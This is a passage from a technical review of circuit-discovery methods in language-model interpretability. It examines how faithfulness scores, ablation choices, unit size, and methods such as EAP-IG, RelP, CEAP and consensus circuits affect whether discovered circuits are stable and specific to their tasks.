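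For each task, Geng and colleagues drew 30 sets of 100 discovery prompts and ran four search methods (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP) on each set. Edge-SP learns which edges to keep through training. They cut all 1,680 circuits to the size of the task's reference circuit so that no circuit could score higher just by being larger.

They then scored each circuit on faithfulness and held-out behaviour. Faithfulness was measured by the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's on 100 prompts. Held-out behaviour was the share of another 100 prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the model. For Greater-Than, any later year counted as correct. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the more faithful one did worse on held-out behaviour.

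The table shows how often the more faithful of two circuits did worse. In each pair, the same method found both circuits for the same task, and activations from other prompts served as replacements. The loss is how many percentage points worse the more faithful circuit did, averaged over the misranked pairs.

| Method | Pretrained models: pairs misranked | Average loss | InterpBench: pairs misranked | Average loss |
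|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 7.2% | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 2.5% | 0.11 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 8.4% | 0.34 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 16.2% | 0.12 |

An uninformative score would misrank about half the pairs, apart from ties. Faithfulness does better, but for EAP-IG in the pretrained models it still misranked nearly one pair in four.

Most of these mistakes made little difference. In the pretrained models, the median loss was 0.67 percentage points. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 test prompts with three different sources of replacement activations, so on most of these tasks the median loss equals two answers out of 300. A gap this small could easily reverse on another set of test prompts. The loss was 5 points or more in only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs.

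The two scores can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the model gives one answer a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.49. Circuit A gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and circuit B gives them 0.95 and 0.05. Only B picks the same answer as the model, but the KL divergence is 0.0008 for A and 0.80 for B. A reproduces the model's uncertainty almost exactly, and many researchers would consider it the better circuit. Held-out behaviour is not an independent standard either, because Geng and colleagues measured it while replacing activations outside the circuit. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

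Zero ablation made the misrankings more serious. When Geng and colleagues used it to measure faithfulness, the score misranked 41 percent of the pairs in the pretrained models, and 506 of those 2,192 pairs lost at least 5 points.

In a separate experiment without any search, they swapped some parts of each reference circuit for others. Between the altered Greater-Than circuits, misranking rose from 4.4 percent with activations from other prompts to 53.4 percent with zero ablation, and the average loss was 25.5 points. Choosing the more faithful circuit under zero ablation was therefore no better than chance on this task. When the original IOI circuit was compared with an altered one, however, zero ablation misranked only 3.9 percent of pairs, while average activations misranked 33.9 percent.

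Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, and a circuit may score well because the replacements affect it little, not because it reproduces the model's computation. They took 100 misranked pairs and restored the original activations on some connections outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, the circuit with better held-out behaviour then had the better faithfulness score.

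The test covered up to 50 sets of connections for each pair, and a success counted only if it also held on new prompts. The result shows that the replaced activations can determine which circuit scores higher. To show that the replacements favour worse circuits in particular, a researcher would also need to know how often the same procedure overturns correct rankings.

### EAP and EAP-IG on a known circuit

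On InterpBench task 97, the difference between good and bad circuits was far too large to be noise. EAP's circuits gave the model's answer only 25.8 percent of the time on average, while EAP-IG's circuits and the reference circuit gave it 100 percent of the time. Both methods used the same discovery prompts and kept 127 edges, so the difference came from how they scored the edges. More prompts would not necessarily have helped EAP. Such a large failure was unusual, since EAP's circuits averaged over 95 percent on eight of the ten InterpBench tasks.

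The 30 EAP-IG circuits for this task were all different, although they matched the model's answers equally well. One likely reason is the size of the reference circuit. The known computation has only 20 edges, but Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of its components to make sure the circuit ran correctly. Many of the 127 edges in each EAP-IG circuit may therefore hardly matter, and these can change with each draw of prompts.

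### Thousands of settings for one task

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied one task in one model, IOI in GPT-2 small, under 15,840 combinations of settings. The settings, all from published work, were the discovery objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the threshold that determines circuit size, the wording of the prompts and the sample of prompts. Just under half of the combinations (7,561) yielded a circuit, with sizes from 10 to 10,000 edges.

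The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file the same account. To test this, a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate it and how large it is. The statements differed for 73 percent of circuit pairs. The most common statement, from 41 percent of the circuits, described a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28 percent, described a small one mainly in the late layers.

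The sample of prompts had almost no influence on this result. Comparing only circuits found with the same sample lowered the share of differing statements from 73.2 to 73.1 percent, while comparing only circuits found with the same evaluation metric lowered it to 59.4 percent. The edges may still change under resampling, because many of them can change without affecting a statement about layers and size.

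Circuit size had a much larger influence. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27 percent of pairs, compared with 42 percent for random circuits of the same sizes. The searches therefore recover some information about where the model performs the task, but not enough for two analysts to agree reliably.

However, the comparison with random circuits depends heavily on circuit size. With 10 edges, statements differed in 45 percent of pairs for circuits found by search and 73 percent for random ones. With 1,000 edges, they differed in 51 percent of pairs for circuits found by search and never for random ones. A random circuit that large includes edges from every attention head and MLP block, so it always produces the same uninformative statement.

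Mahale also reports that the circuits hardly overlap, with a median Jaccard index of 0.04. Much of this comes from differences in circuit size. About a third of the circuits have 10 edges and more than a quarter have 10,000, and the index between a circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 can be at most 0.001. Given the number of circuits of each size, about 47 percent of pairs could not have exceeded 0.04.

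### Are different circuits interchangeable?

To compare what the circuits do, Mahale recorded whether each one answered each prompt correctly. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 percent of prompts on average. Circuits with similar accuracy agree on many prompts by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two circuits are right and wrong on exactly the same prompts, and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so knowing that one circuit fails on a prompt barely helps predict whether another will. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. This appears to contradict Bayat Makou and colleagues, who found that circuits with different edges were largely interchangeable, though several differences between the studies could explain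 the conflict.

Many of Mahale's circuits barely perform the task. Accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 percent, depending on circuit size, and 51 percent is about chance for a choice between two names. Two circuits that answer at random, independently of each other, have a kappa of about zero. Such pairs are weak evidence that the model has different mechanisms for IOI, because neither circuit has captured one. The circuits in the four larger Pythia models averaged 88 to 96 percent on their own prompts.

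Among accurate circuits, the two studies' results are much closer than their conclusions suggest. At the circuit size with the highest agreement, Mahale's circuits were both right or both wrong on 92 percent of prompts, compared with 78 to 93 percent in the four larger Pythia models. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, but two circuits that are each right on 95 percent of prompts can disagree on at most 10 percent, so kappa depends on a small number of errors. If those errors occur where the model scores competing answers almost equally, small differences between the circuits could determine which prompts each one gets wrong.

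The studies also differ in what they varied. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly changed the words in the prompts. Mahale also changed the search, the ablation and the metric, and the Tracr example shows that a different ablation can require a different circuit. Mahale doesn't say which ablation produced the right and wrong answers used to calculate kappa. If each circuit was tested under the ablation used to find it, some of the disagreement would come from the ablations used in testing. The tasks and models differ too, and copying a word from a repeated sequence may leave less room for alternative mechanisms than choosing between two names. Mahale has pre-registered a smaller version of the study in Pythia-160M, which would remove one of these differences.

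A fairer test of interchangeability would use accurate circuits of the same size that differ only in the prompts used to find them. The researcher would run them on the same new prompts with the same ablation, then compare their logit differences on each prompt. Logit differences show whether two circuits nearly agree, which can't be seen from whether each answer was right or wrong.

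## Whether a stable circuit is specific to its task

A circuit can pass both resampling and ablation tests without being specific to its task. Suppose a search method ignores the answers to a set of addition prompts and always picks the 100 edges with the largest activations. If these edges are equally active on recipes and news reports, every bootstrap sample would give the same circuit, for a Jaccard index of 1. Removing the edges would also stop the model from adding, because the model needs them to process any text.

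### Reuse and the specificity gap

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani tested whether circuits are consistent within a task and specific to it. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard sets of school science questions. They studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with up to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they searched for circuits using 1,000 prompts and measured accuracy on 200 others.

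They scored the parts of each model with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), a related method that uses a modified gradient. They also compared two sizes of unit: whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and single neurons inside the MLP blocks.

Each prompt first gets its own circuit, the K percent of units with the highest scores. The task circuit is a consensus circuit, containing every unit that appears in at least P percent of the prompt circuits. In the main setting, K is 10 and P is 50. Reuse measures how much of a typical prompt's circuit the task circuit covers:

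reuse = average over prompts of (units in both the prompt's circuit and the task circuit) / (units in the prompt's circuit)

If a prompt's circuit has 30 units and 24 of them belong to the task circuit, reuse for that prompt is 0.8.

Reuse compares single prompts, so low reuse doesn't mean the task circuit would change if the researcher drew another 1,000 prompts. With that many prompts, the standard error of a unit's selection frequency is at most 1.6 percentage points, so only units close to the 50 percent cutoff are likely to enter or leave the circuit.

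To test whether a task circuit matters, Li and Subramani set its units to zero and compared the damage with that from a matched random control. The control is a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of units and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. They define

necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

A circuit can pass this test because every task needs it. The specificity gap therefore compares the task's own circuit with the circuits of other tasks:

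specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task by removing its own circuit − average accuracy lost on it by removing each of the other five tasks' circuits

Suppose a model solves 95 percent of addition problems. If accuracy falls to 20 percent when the addition circuit is removed, and to an average of 85 percent when a circuit for another task is removed instead, the difference between the two drops is 75 − 10 = 65 points. If removing the other circuits also reduces accuracy to 20 percent, the difference is zero.

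### Consistent components and specific neurons

| Unit and method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Component circuits were consistent across prompts but not specific to their task. Under EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits had much larger specificity gaps but very little reuse from prompt to prompt.

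The average gap for RelP was 5.4 points, but it was 13 to 14 points in the two Gemma models and between −1 and 1 in the other three. The neuron circuit for IOI was also an exception, since removing it left IOI accuracy unchanged. That circuit contains only MLP neurons, whereas the known IOI mechanism works mainly through attention heads.

A specificity gap of zero is ambiguous if both ablations leave little accuracy. This is a concern for the EAP-IG component circuits because the addition circuit contains about 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, and the models could retain few abilities without them. The addition circuit also leaves too few MLP blocks for a matched control, so the controls for these circuits must have differed from them in size or composition. The circuits' necessity scores may therefore partly reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks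 and removing heads.

Li and Subramani also ran a test that is less open to this objection. For each pair of tasks, they separated the components shared by both circuits from those found in only one, and removed each group separately. They used the strictest consensus circuits, which include only components that appear on every prompt. For every task except addition, removing the shared components caused the largest loss. Removing the components exclusive to one task generally harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. But when addition's exclusive components were removed, addition lost 95 percent of its accuracy and the other tasks lost only 25 percent. Component circuits can therefore contain task-specific parts, but they seldom did in these experiments.

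The main results also held when activations were replaced with averages over corrupted prompts instead of zero. The mean gaps for component circuits were then 1.6 points under EAP-IG and 6.9 under RelP.

In another model, OLMo-2-1B, circuits were most consistent before the model had learned to do most of the tasks, which is a further reason not to rely on consistency. Li and Subramani measured reuse at several points in training, counting only components that appeared on at least 95 percent of prompts. Reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 percent depending on the task, and later fell to between 0 and 26 percent for most of training. Accuracy on addition, science questions and colour questions stayed near chance until the final phase of training.

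### What the circuits share

Most of the overlap between component circuits comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the 28 MLP blocks make up 4 percent of the components, yet nearly every addition prompt's 70-component circuit included all of them. The EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks in this model shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads.

One of the three heads sent 76 percent of its attention from the last token to the marker at the start of the text, and 10 percent to the body of the prompt. Heads often attend to this marker when they have little information to move. The other two attended to relevant parts of the prompt in every task, such as digits in addition and names in IOI. Li and Subramani call this preliminary evidence of general-purpose machinery. The evidence comes from 16 prompts per task, and they did not analyse what the 14 MLP blocks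 do.

In the Gemma models, EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks is enough to explain very high overlap. Two random selections of 24 of the 26 MLP blocks would have a Jaccard index of about 0.86. The usual correction for chance does not account for this tendency, because it assumes that all 234 components are equally likely to enter a circuit, which puts the chance index at only 0.05.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, argued that overlap between tasks can also mean that the model uses one algorithm for both. In GPT-2 Medium, they compared IOI with a task in which the model reads the colours of three objects and must name the colour of one. Of the 32 attention heads in either circuit, 25 were in both, a Jaccard index of 0.78. In both tasks, the model detects a repeated word and uses it to decide what to copy.

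Li and Subramani object that such overlap doesn't distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. This is a fair criticism of the 78 percent figure, but Merullo and colleagues had stronger evidence than the overlap. They adjusted four heads so that the colour circuit behaved more like the IOI circuit, and accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6 to 93.7 percent. Later heads responded as the IOI explanation predicted. They also note that the Greater-Than circuit shares almost nothing with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Because they traced connections only between attention heads, widely used MLP blocks could not have inflated the overlap.

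### How RelP works and why methods disagree

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, set out to make attribution patching more accurate without running it at several points between two prompts, as EAP-IG does. RelP still uses the change in a component's output, but multiplies it by a propagation coefficient instead of a gradient:

RelP(component) = (output patched in − original output) · (propagation coefficient)

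The propagation coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output backwards through a network and divides credit for it among the inputs of each layer. The researcher runs the model normally but treats certain quantities as constants on the backward pass, including the attention weights, the scale factor in each normalization step and the nonlinear part of each activation function. Where the model multiplies two signals, each receives half the credit. The remaining operations are linear, so small local changes in slope no longer distort the estimate.

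RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 Large, its scores for MLP outputs correlated at 0.956 with exact patching effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

Because RelP holds attention weights constant, it does not measure a component's effect on where later heads attend. The inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work by steering later heads away from the repeated name, so RelP could undervalue such heads on every sample.

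In Li and Subramani's results, changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56 with EAP-IG and about 0.38 with RelP. The two methods' scores for the same prompt had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36.

The difference in circuit size explains only part of the disagreement. For addition in Qwen3-4B, the EAP-IG circuit had about 100 components and the RelP circuit about 67, but circuits of these sizes could have an index of up to 0.67. The methods also evaluated their gradients at different points, since Li and Subramani computed RelP only on the corrupted prompt. Comparing the methods on the same patching direction would show how much of the disagreement comes from RelP's modified gradient.

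Several circuits may work equally well, so low agreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC, EAP and a pruning method each found several high-quality circuits for one task, with small and highly variable overlap. Even so, high stability under one method doesn't justify calling its result "the" circuit for a task when another reasonable method returns mostly different parts.

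### CircuitProbe and the same layers for any text

*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) reports perfect stability for a different kind of circuit. It defines a "reasoning circuit" as a block of neighbouring layers that improves a model's reasoning when the model runs through it twice. Testing every block takes hours, so CircuitProbe uses activation statistics to predict good candidates.

It runs the model on 10 to 50 texts and measures, for example, how far each layer moves the residual stream:

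change at layer i = length of (stream after layer i − stream after layer i − 1)

In the first few layers, this change varies greatly from one layer to the next. CircuitProbe gives a high stability score to blocks where the variation settles down, particularly just after a stretch of high variation. A separate anomaly score identifies blocks with unusually large changes that also differ between texts. CircuitProbe rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 and ranks each block by the higher one. Neither score depends on whether the model answers a question correctly.

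In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the predicted start of the early block was the same for reasoning texts, general texts and two mixtures. It also stayed the same across five random samples of 20 texts, and the block's end moved by at most one layer. In two Qwen2.5 models, translating the reasoning texts into Hindi, Chinese and French didn't change the start of either the early or the late block.

Panuganti concludes that reasoning circuits are structural properties of the architecture that form during pretraining. But the same results would occur if the measure were insensitive to the task. Layers may move the residual stream in much the same way for any text. If so, even a perfectly stable prediction is no evidence that the block is involved in reasoning. The predicted late block was the last three layers in eight of the nine models, which also fits this explanation. Panuganti compared reasoning with general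 text directly, but this barely improved the predictions, perhaps because the samples were too small.

Running the block twice is a better test, and the results are mixed. In Mistral-7B, repeating the predicted early layers raised accuracy on a reasoning test from 29.4 to 70.6 percent, more than any of the 11 other configurations, but lowered accuracy on a broader set of 250 questions by 5.6 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, repeating the chosen block also improved scores for mathematics and emotional intelligence, so the benefits were not confined to reasoning.

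The reasoning test seems to have had very few questions. All its reported scores are multiples of 1/17, so the 5.88-point gain in another model, Phi-4, may come from one more correct answer. To decide between the two explanations, a researcher could repeat the predicted blocks and random blocks of the same length, then test both on a larger set of reasoning and non-reasoning tasks. If the predicted blocks help only with reasoning, their location is informative even though the method found it without using reasoning texts.

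### Checks to run alongside resampling

These cases suggest four checks for anyone who claims that a stable circuit explains a task. The first two use ablation. In the addition example, suppose the researcher also finds a circuit for naming capital cities and obtains these invented accuracies:

| Edges removed | Addition | Capital cities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% |
| Addition circuit | 20% | 84% |
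| Capital-city circuit | 87% | 25% |
| Matched random set | 91% | 88% |

Removing each circuit mainly harms performance on its own task, which supports the claim that the circuits are task-specific. If removing the addition circuit had also reduced accuracy on capital cities to 25 percent, the circuit might consist of parts that the model needs for everything.

Whether a circuit appears specific to its task depends on the task it is compared with. In Li and Subramani's study, component circuits for the easy and hard science questions had Jaccard indices of 0.76 to 0.96. RelP circuits for science and colour questions also overlapped substantially, perhaps because both tasks are multiple choice. A researcher should therefore include one comparison task with the same format but different content, and another that differs in both. Otherwise, parts that handle the format could be mistaken for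 parts specific to the task.

Comparing a circuit with random sets of the same number of edges tests only whether the search did better than chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for their 75 copying circuits, and each outperformed 100 random sets. Removing a circuit also reduced copying accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44 percent in the other six. This is convincing evidence that copying needs those edges, but it doesn't show whether other tasks need them too.

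Overlap between tasks, like overlap between families, needs a within-group baseline. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which studies how protein language models detect repeated sequences, has a suitable design. For each of five random seeds, it draws new data, finds a circuit for each task and compares the tasks. A difference between tasks that appears in all five draws is unlikely to come from one unusual sample.

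The other two checks are to repeat the search with a second method and with a finer unit. The second method should make different approximations, since two variants of EAP may share an error. If only some parts appear under both methods, the researcher can test those parts separately. A finer unit shows whether two tasks that share an MLP block use the same computation or only different neurons within it.

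### Choosing the size of the unit

An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block for unrelated purposes. Defining circuits over units this large therefore makes them look both stable across prompts and similar across tasks. Single neurons distinguish tasks better, but a model may use different neurons for different words, numbers or names within one task.

The size of the prompt circuits may also partly explain the low neuron reuse. Ten percent of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000, and many of them probably have very small effects. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reached near-perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with about 200 neurons. They averaged RelP scores over 300 prompt pairs for each sentence type before selecting neurons, then tested the circuits on 40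 new pairs. A small set of neurons can therefore work across prompts of one type, even if circuits from single prompts share few neurons. But smaller prompt circuits don't remove the trade-off, because Li and Subramani found much lower reuse for neurons than for components at every size they tried, down to 1 percent.

Learned features, such as the sparse autoencoder features in CircuitSteer, are a possible compromise, because researchers hope that each one represents a single concept. Li and Subramani tried them in Gemma 2 2B with EAP-IG:

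| Unit | Mean reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of full accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Components | At least 91% on every task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Learned features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Most of the improvement in consistency came from addition, where reuse rose from 4 to 41 percent. Feature circuits averaged 226 units, compared with 2,242 neurons for neuron circuits. A larger set of features did not increase reuse on the three tasks tested.

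These results are preliminary because they cover one model and one family of autoencoders. The comparison also changes both the type of unit and its location, since the features describe the residual stream after each layer while the neurons are inside the MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues also note that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce activations exactly, that one concept may split into several features, and that a specific feature may absorb part of a more general one. Splitting could make a circuit look unstable even when the model performs the same computation on every prompt.

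The IOI results show that a stable set of features can leave out those responsible for the behaviour of interest. Removing the 256 features common to at least half the prompts left accuracy at 100 percent, but removing each prompt's own top 10 percent made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each prompt's own set was much larger, at roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features. Removing a random set of that size would show how much of the damage came from the number of features removed.

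## Methods that make localization more stable

Researchers can make localization more stable by scoring edges more accurately, by filtering or combining the scores before selecting edges, or by repeating the search and keeping the edges that recur. Most of these methods reduce sampling noise, but they help less when problem families use different edges or when the model has redundant pathways.

### Scoring edges by conductance

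Wu and colleagues designed CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching) to replace EAP-IG. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient over K steps between the two prompts by the total change in the writer's output, while CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step:

EAP-IG(e) = (total change in the writer's output) · (1/K) × sum, for k = 1 to K, of the gradient at step k

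CEAP(e) = sum, for k = 1 to K, of (change in the writer's output during step k) · (gradient at step k)

(Changes here run from corrupted to clean, so a helpful edge has a positive score.) The two scores agree if the writer's output changes by the same amount in every step. In a nonlinear network it usually doesn't. This invented example has two steps, and each writer's output is a single number:

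| | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output, step 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Change in output, step 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient, step 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, step 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| EAP-IG score | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 |
| CEAP score | 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.8 | 2 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.0 |

If the effects of the two edges add up and each gradient is constant throughout its step, patching A changes the measure of behaviour by 0.8 and patching B changes it by 1.0. CEAP ranks the edges correctly, but EAP-IG reverses their order because it weights the high early gradient and the low later one equally, although most of A's change came later.

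Wu and colleagues prove that when the measure is a sum of separate branches, CEAP gives one branch a larger absolute score than another exactly when patching the first has a larger effect. They also construct a case in which EAP-IG gets this order wrong. A transformer is not a sum of separate branches, because later components combine the outputs of earlier ones, so they present correct ordering in the separate-branch case as a minimum requirement for a scoring method.

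Wu and colleagues compared CEAP with EAP-IG on IOI, Greater-Than and SVA in four models, the largest being Pythia-2.8B. For each task, they used the four sets of 1,000 prompts described earlier and ran a separate search for each template. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another more than EAP-IG's did, or about as much. The paper plots this overlap for each template and circuit size but gives no overall figure for the gain. Both methods used 200 steps, so too few steps are unlikely to explain the difference.

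The theorem alone doesn't explain this result, because it concerns the order of edges on one prompt pair, not variation between prompts. Wu and colleagues believe that EAP-IG behaves like a noisy version of CEAP, which is plausible but untested. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful. In GPT-2 XL, they reached a low error with fewer edges for nearly all SVA templates, but the results for IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive.

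CEAP reduces the error in edge scores, but an edge's true effect still varies from prompt to prompt. CEAP may also help with redundant pathways, because the scores for a set of edges that together carry all the relevant information add up to the model's full effect. In the earlier example, patching either of two routes lowered the measure by only 0.1, but patching both lowered it by 3.0. If each route were a single edge, their CEAP scores would add up to 3.0, so at least one would be 1.5 or more. CEAP does not address differences between problem families, so Wu and colleagues searched each template separately.

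### Filtering out unstable scores

In the contest that Arad and colleagues organized on the MIB benchmark, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how edges are selected. Across 10 samples, the sign changes mentioned earlier affected 9.1 percent of edges for IOI in GPT-2 small and 6.5 percent for the object-colour questions in Qwen-2.5, excluding edges with a mean score of almost zero.

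Their filter scores every edge on 10 bootstrap samples and computes an interval:

mean score ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the 10 scores) / √10

An edge stays only if its whole interval lies above a fixed positive threshold or below the matching negative one. Its final score is the mean.

This filter is lenient because it divides the standard deviation across bootstrap samples by √10. The standard deviation already estimates the uncertainty from using a limited number of prompts, so dividing it makes the interval about three times too narrow to reflect that uncertainty. If the threshold is zero, an edge with a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.010 has an interval from 0.004 to 0.016 and is kept, although about one bootstrap sample in six would give it a negative score. Leaving out the division would make the filter stricter.

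The table shows the effect of the filter alone on the validation prompts. MIB's two scores are performance (higher is better) and distance (lower is better).

| Task | Model | Performance, unfiltered | Performance, filtered | Distance, unfiltered | Distance, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
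| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Object colours | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Object colours | Gemma-2 2B | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Easy science questions | Gemma-2 2B | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

Performance improved in all six cases, by 1 to 16 percent, but the circuits moved further from the full model's behaviour in four of them. One possible reason is that many weak edges have uncertain scores individually but matter together.

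For the public test sets, Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with an optimization method that searches for the connected set of edges with the highest total score. This improved performance in four of six cases, with the largest gain for Qwen-2.5 on IOI, from 2.27 to 2.51. On the private test sets, a version that also reserved a share of the circuit for helpful edges outperformed EAP-IG in seven of nine cases. Arad and colleagues suggest that removing edges with inconsistent effects acts as regularization, which keeps a method from fitting the quirks of its sample. The contest did not measure whether the filtered circuits change less on new prompts.

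Filtering edges by sign can remove only part of the sampling noise. Most unstable edges lie near the selection cutoff, and many of them have clearly positive scores, so they pass the filter and still enter the circuit on some samples but not others. The filter can also make differences between families worse. An edge that helps with equations but works against the answer in word problems may have an average score close to zero, and the filter would remove it even though it matters in both families.

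### Combining several scoring methods

A second entry to the same contest, by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), also titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores of several methods, reasoning that each might be biased towards different parts of the model. Averaging worked better than taking the lowest score, which resembles keeping only edges that every method selects, or the highest, which resembles keeping edges that any method selects.

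The table shows average scores on the private test sets for three combinations, tested on IOI in GPT-2 small and on IOI and the object-colour questions in Qwen-2.5.

| Method | Performance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG alone | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of EAP and two versions of EAP-IG | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge pruning that starts from EAP-IG scores | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 1.83 | 0.03 |

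Edge pruning learns through training which edges to keep. Averaging the three gradient methods brought no overall gain, and results improved only when edge pruning was included. This supports combining methods that work differently, though three task-model pairs are a small test.

Mondorf and colleagues did not resample the prompts, and there is reason to expect only a modest effect on stability. If every method uses the same prompts, an unusual sample may push all their scores in the same direction. For m methods with equally noisy scores and a correlation of ρ between their errors,

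variance of the average = (variance of one method) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

Averaging three methods whose sampling errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8 reduces the standard deviation by only 7 percent. Averaging therefore corrects errors specific to one method better than it corrects sampling noise. It also cannot recover an edge that matters only in a problem family missing from the prompts.

### Consensus circuits

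Suppose a researcher builds a consensus circuit from 100 searches on bootstrap samples of the addition prompts, and each search returns 100 edges. Of the edges that appear at all, 40 appear in every search, 20 in 95 searches, 30 in 70 searches and 80 in 25 searches. The choice of threshold then has these consequences, with invented faithfulness scores:

| Minimum selection frequency | Edges in the consensus | Share of an average search's circuit covered | Faithfulness |
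|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 80% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 60 | 59% | 0.74 |
| 100% | 40 | 40% | 0.41 |

If a single search has a faithfulness of 0.88, the 50 percent consensus circuit is only slightly less faithful. Requiring unanimity keeps only very reliable edges, but the resulting circuit no longer performs the task.

With a 100 percent threshold, the set of edges that qualify also depends on how many searches the researcher runs. An edge that each search selects with probability 0.99 has a 90 percent chance of appearing in all of 10 searches, but only a 37 percent chance of appearing in all of 100. Running more searches therefore shrinks the set even when the model and the prompts stay the same. A 90 percent threshold doesn't have this problem, although an edge with a true selection frequency close to 90 percent can still fall on either side.

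Consensus reduces sampling noise by excluding edges that appear only occasionally. It can also drop both pathways when two are redundant. Researchers can test whether the consensus itself is stable by repeating the whole procedure on new sets of prompts. The 0.8 guideline for the Jaccard index could then apply to the resulting consensus circuits.

### Varying the settings in CIRCUS

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and varies how much it prunes an attribution graph, which traces one answer to one prompt through learned features and the connections between them. It prunes the graph under several settings, counts how often each edge survives, and keeps the edges that survive every time. It classifies the other edges that survive in at least half of the settings as possible alternatives, and the rest as noise.

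The main measure of coverage is influence retained, which is the sum of the absolute weights of the kept edges divided by the sum for the whole graph. When five feature thresholds were combined with five edge thresholds, about 180 to 265 edges survived all 25 settings and retained 72 to 74 percent of the influence. A simpler version with three settings kept 625 edges and 78 percent of the influence.

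The three-setting result is less informative than it seems because each setting was stricter than the last in every respect, so the edges common to all three were those of the strictest setting. Parekh points this out and recommends settings that are strict about features and lenient about edges, or the reverse. With nine such settings, the consensus matched one of the individual settings on only 8 of 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and on none of 20 in Llama-3.2-1B.

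In Gemma-2-2B, the nine-setting consensus retained 81 percent of the influence on average. It retained more influence than the same number of edges chosen at random from all the pruned graphs on only 37 of the 50 prompts, so influence retained is weak evidence that a consensus has found the right edges. Parekh's activation patching experiment on 20 prompts is more convincing. Patching activations from a prompt with a different answer into the consensus circuit's features moved the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random features and 34.2 for all the features in the pruned graphs.

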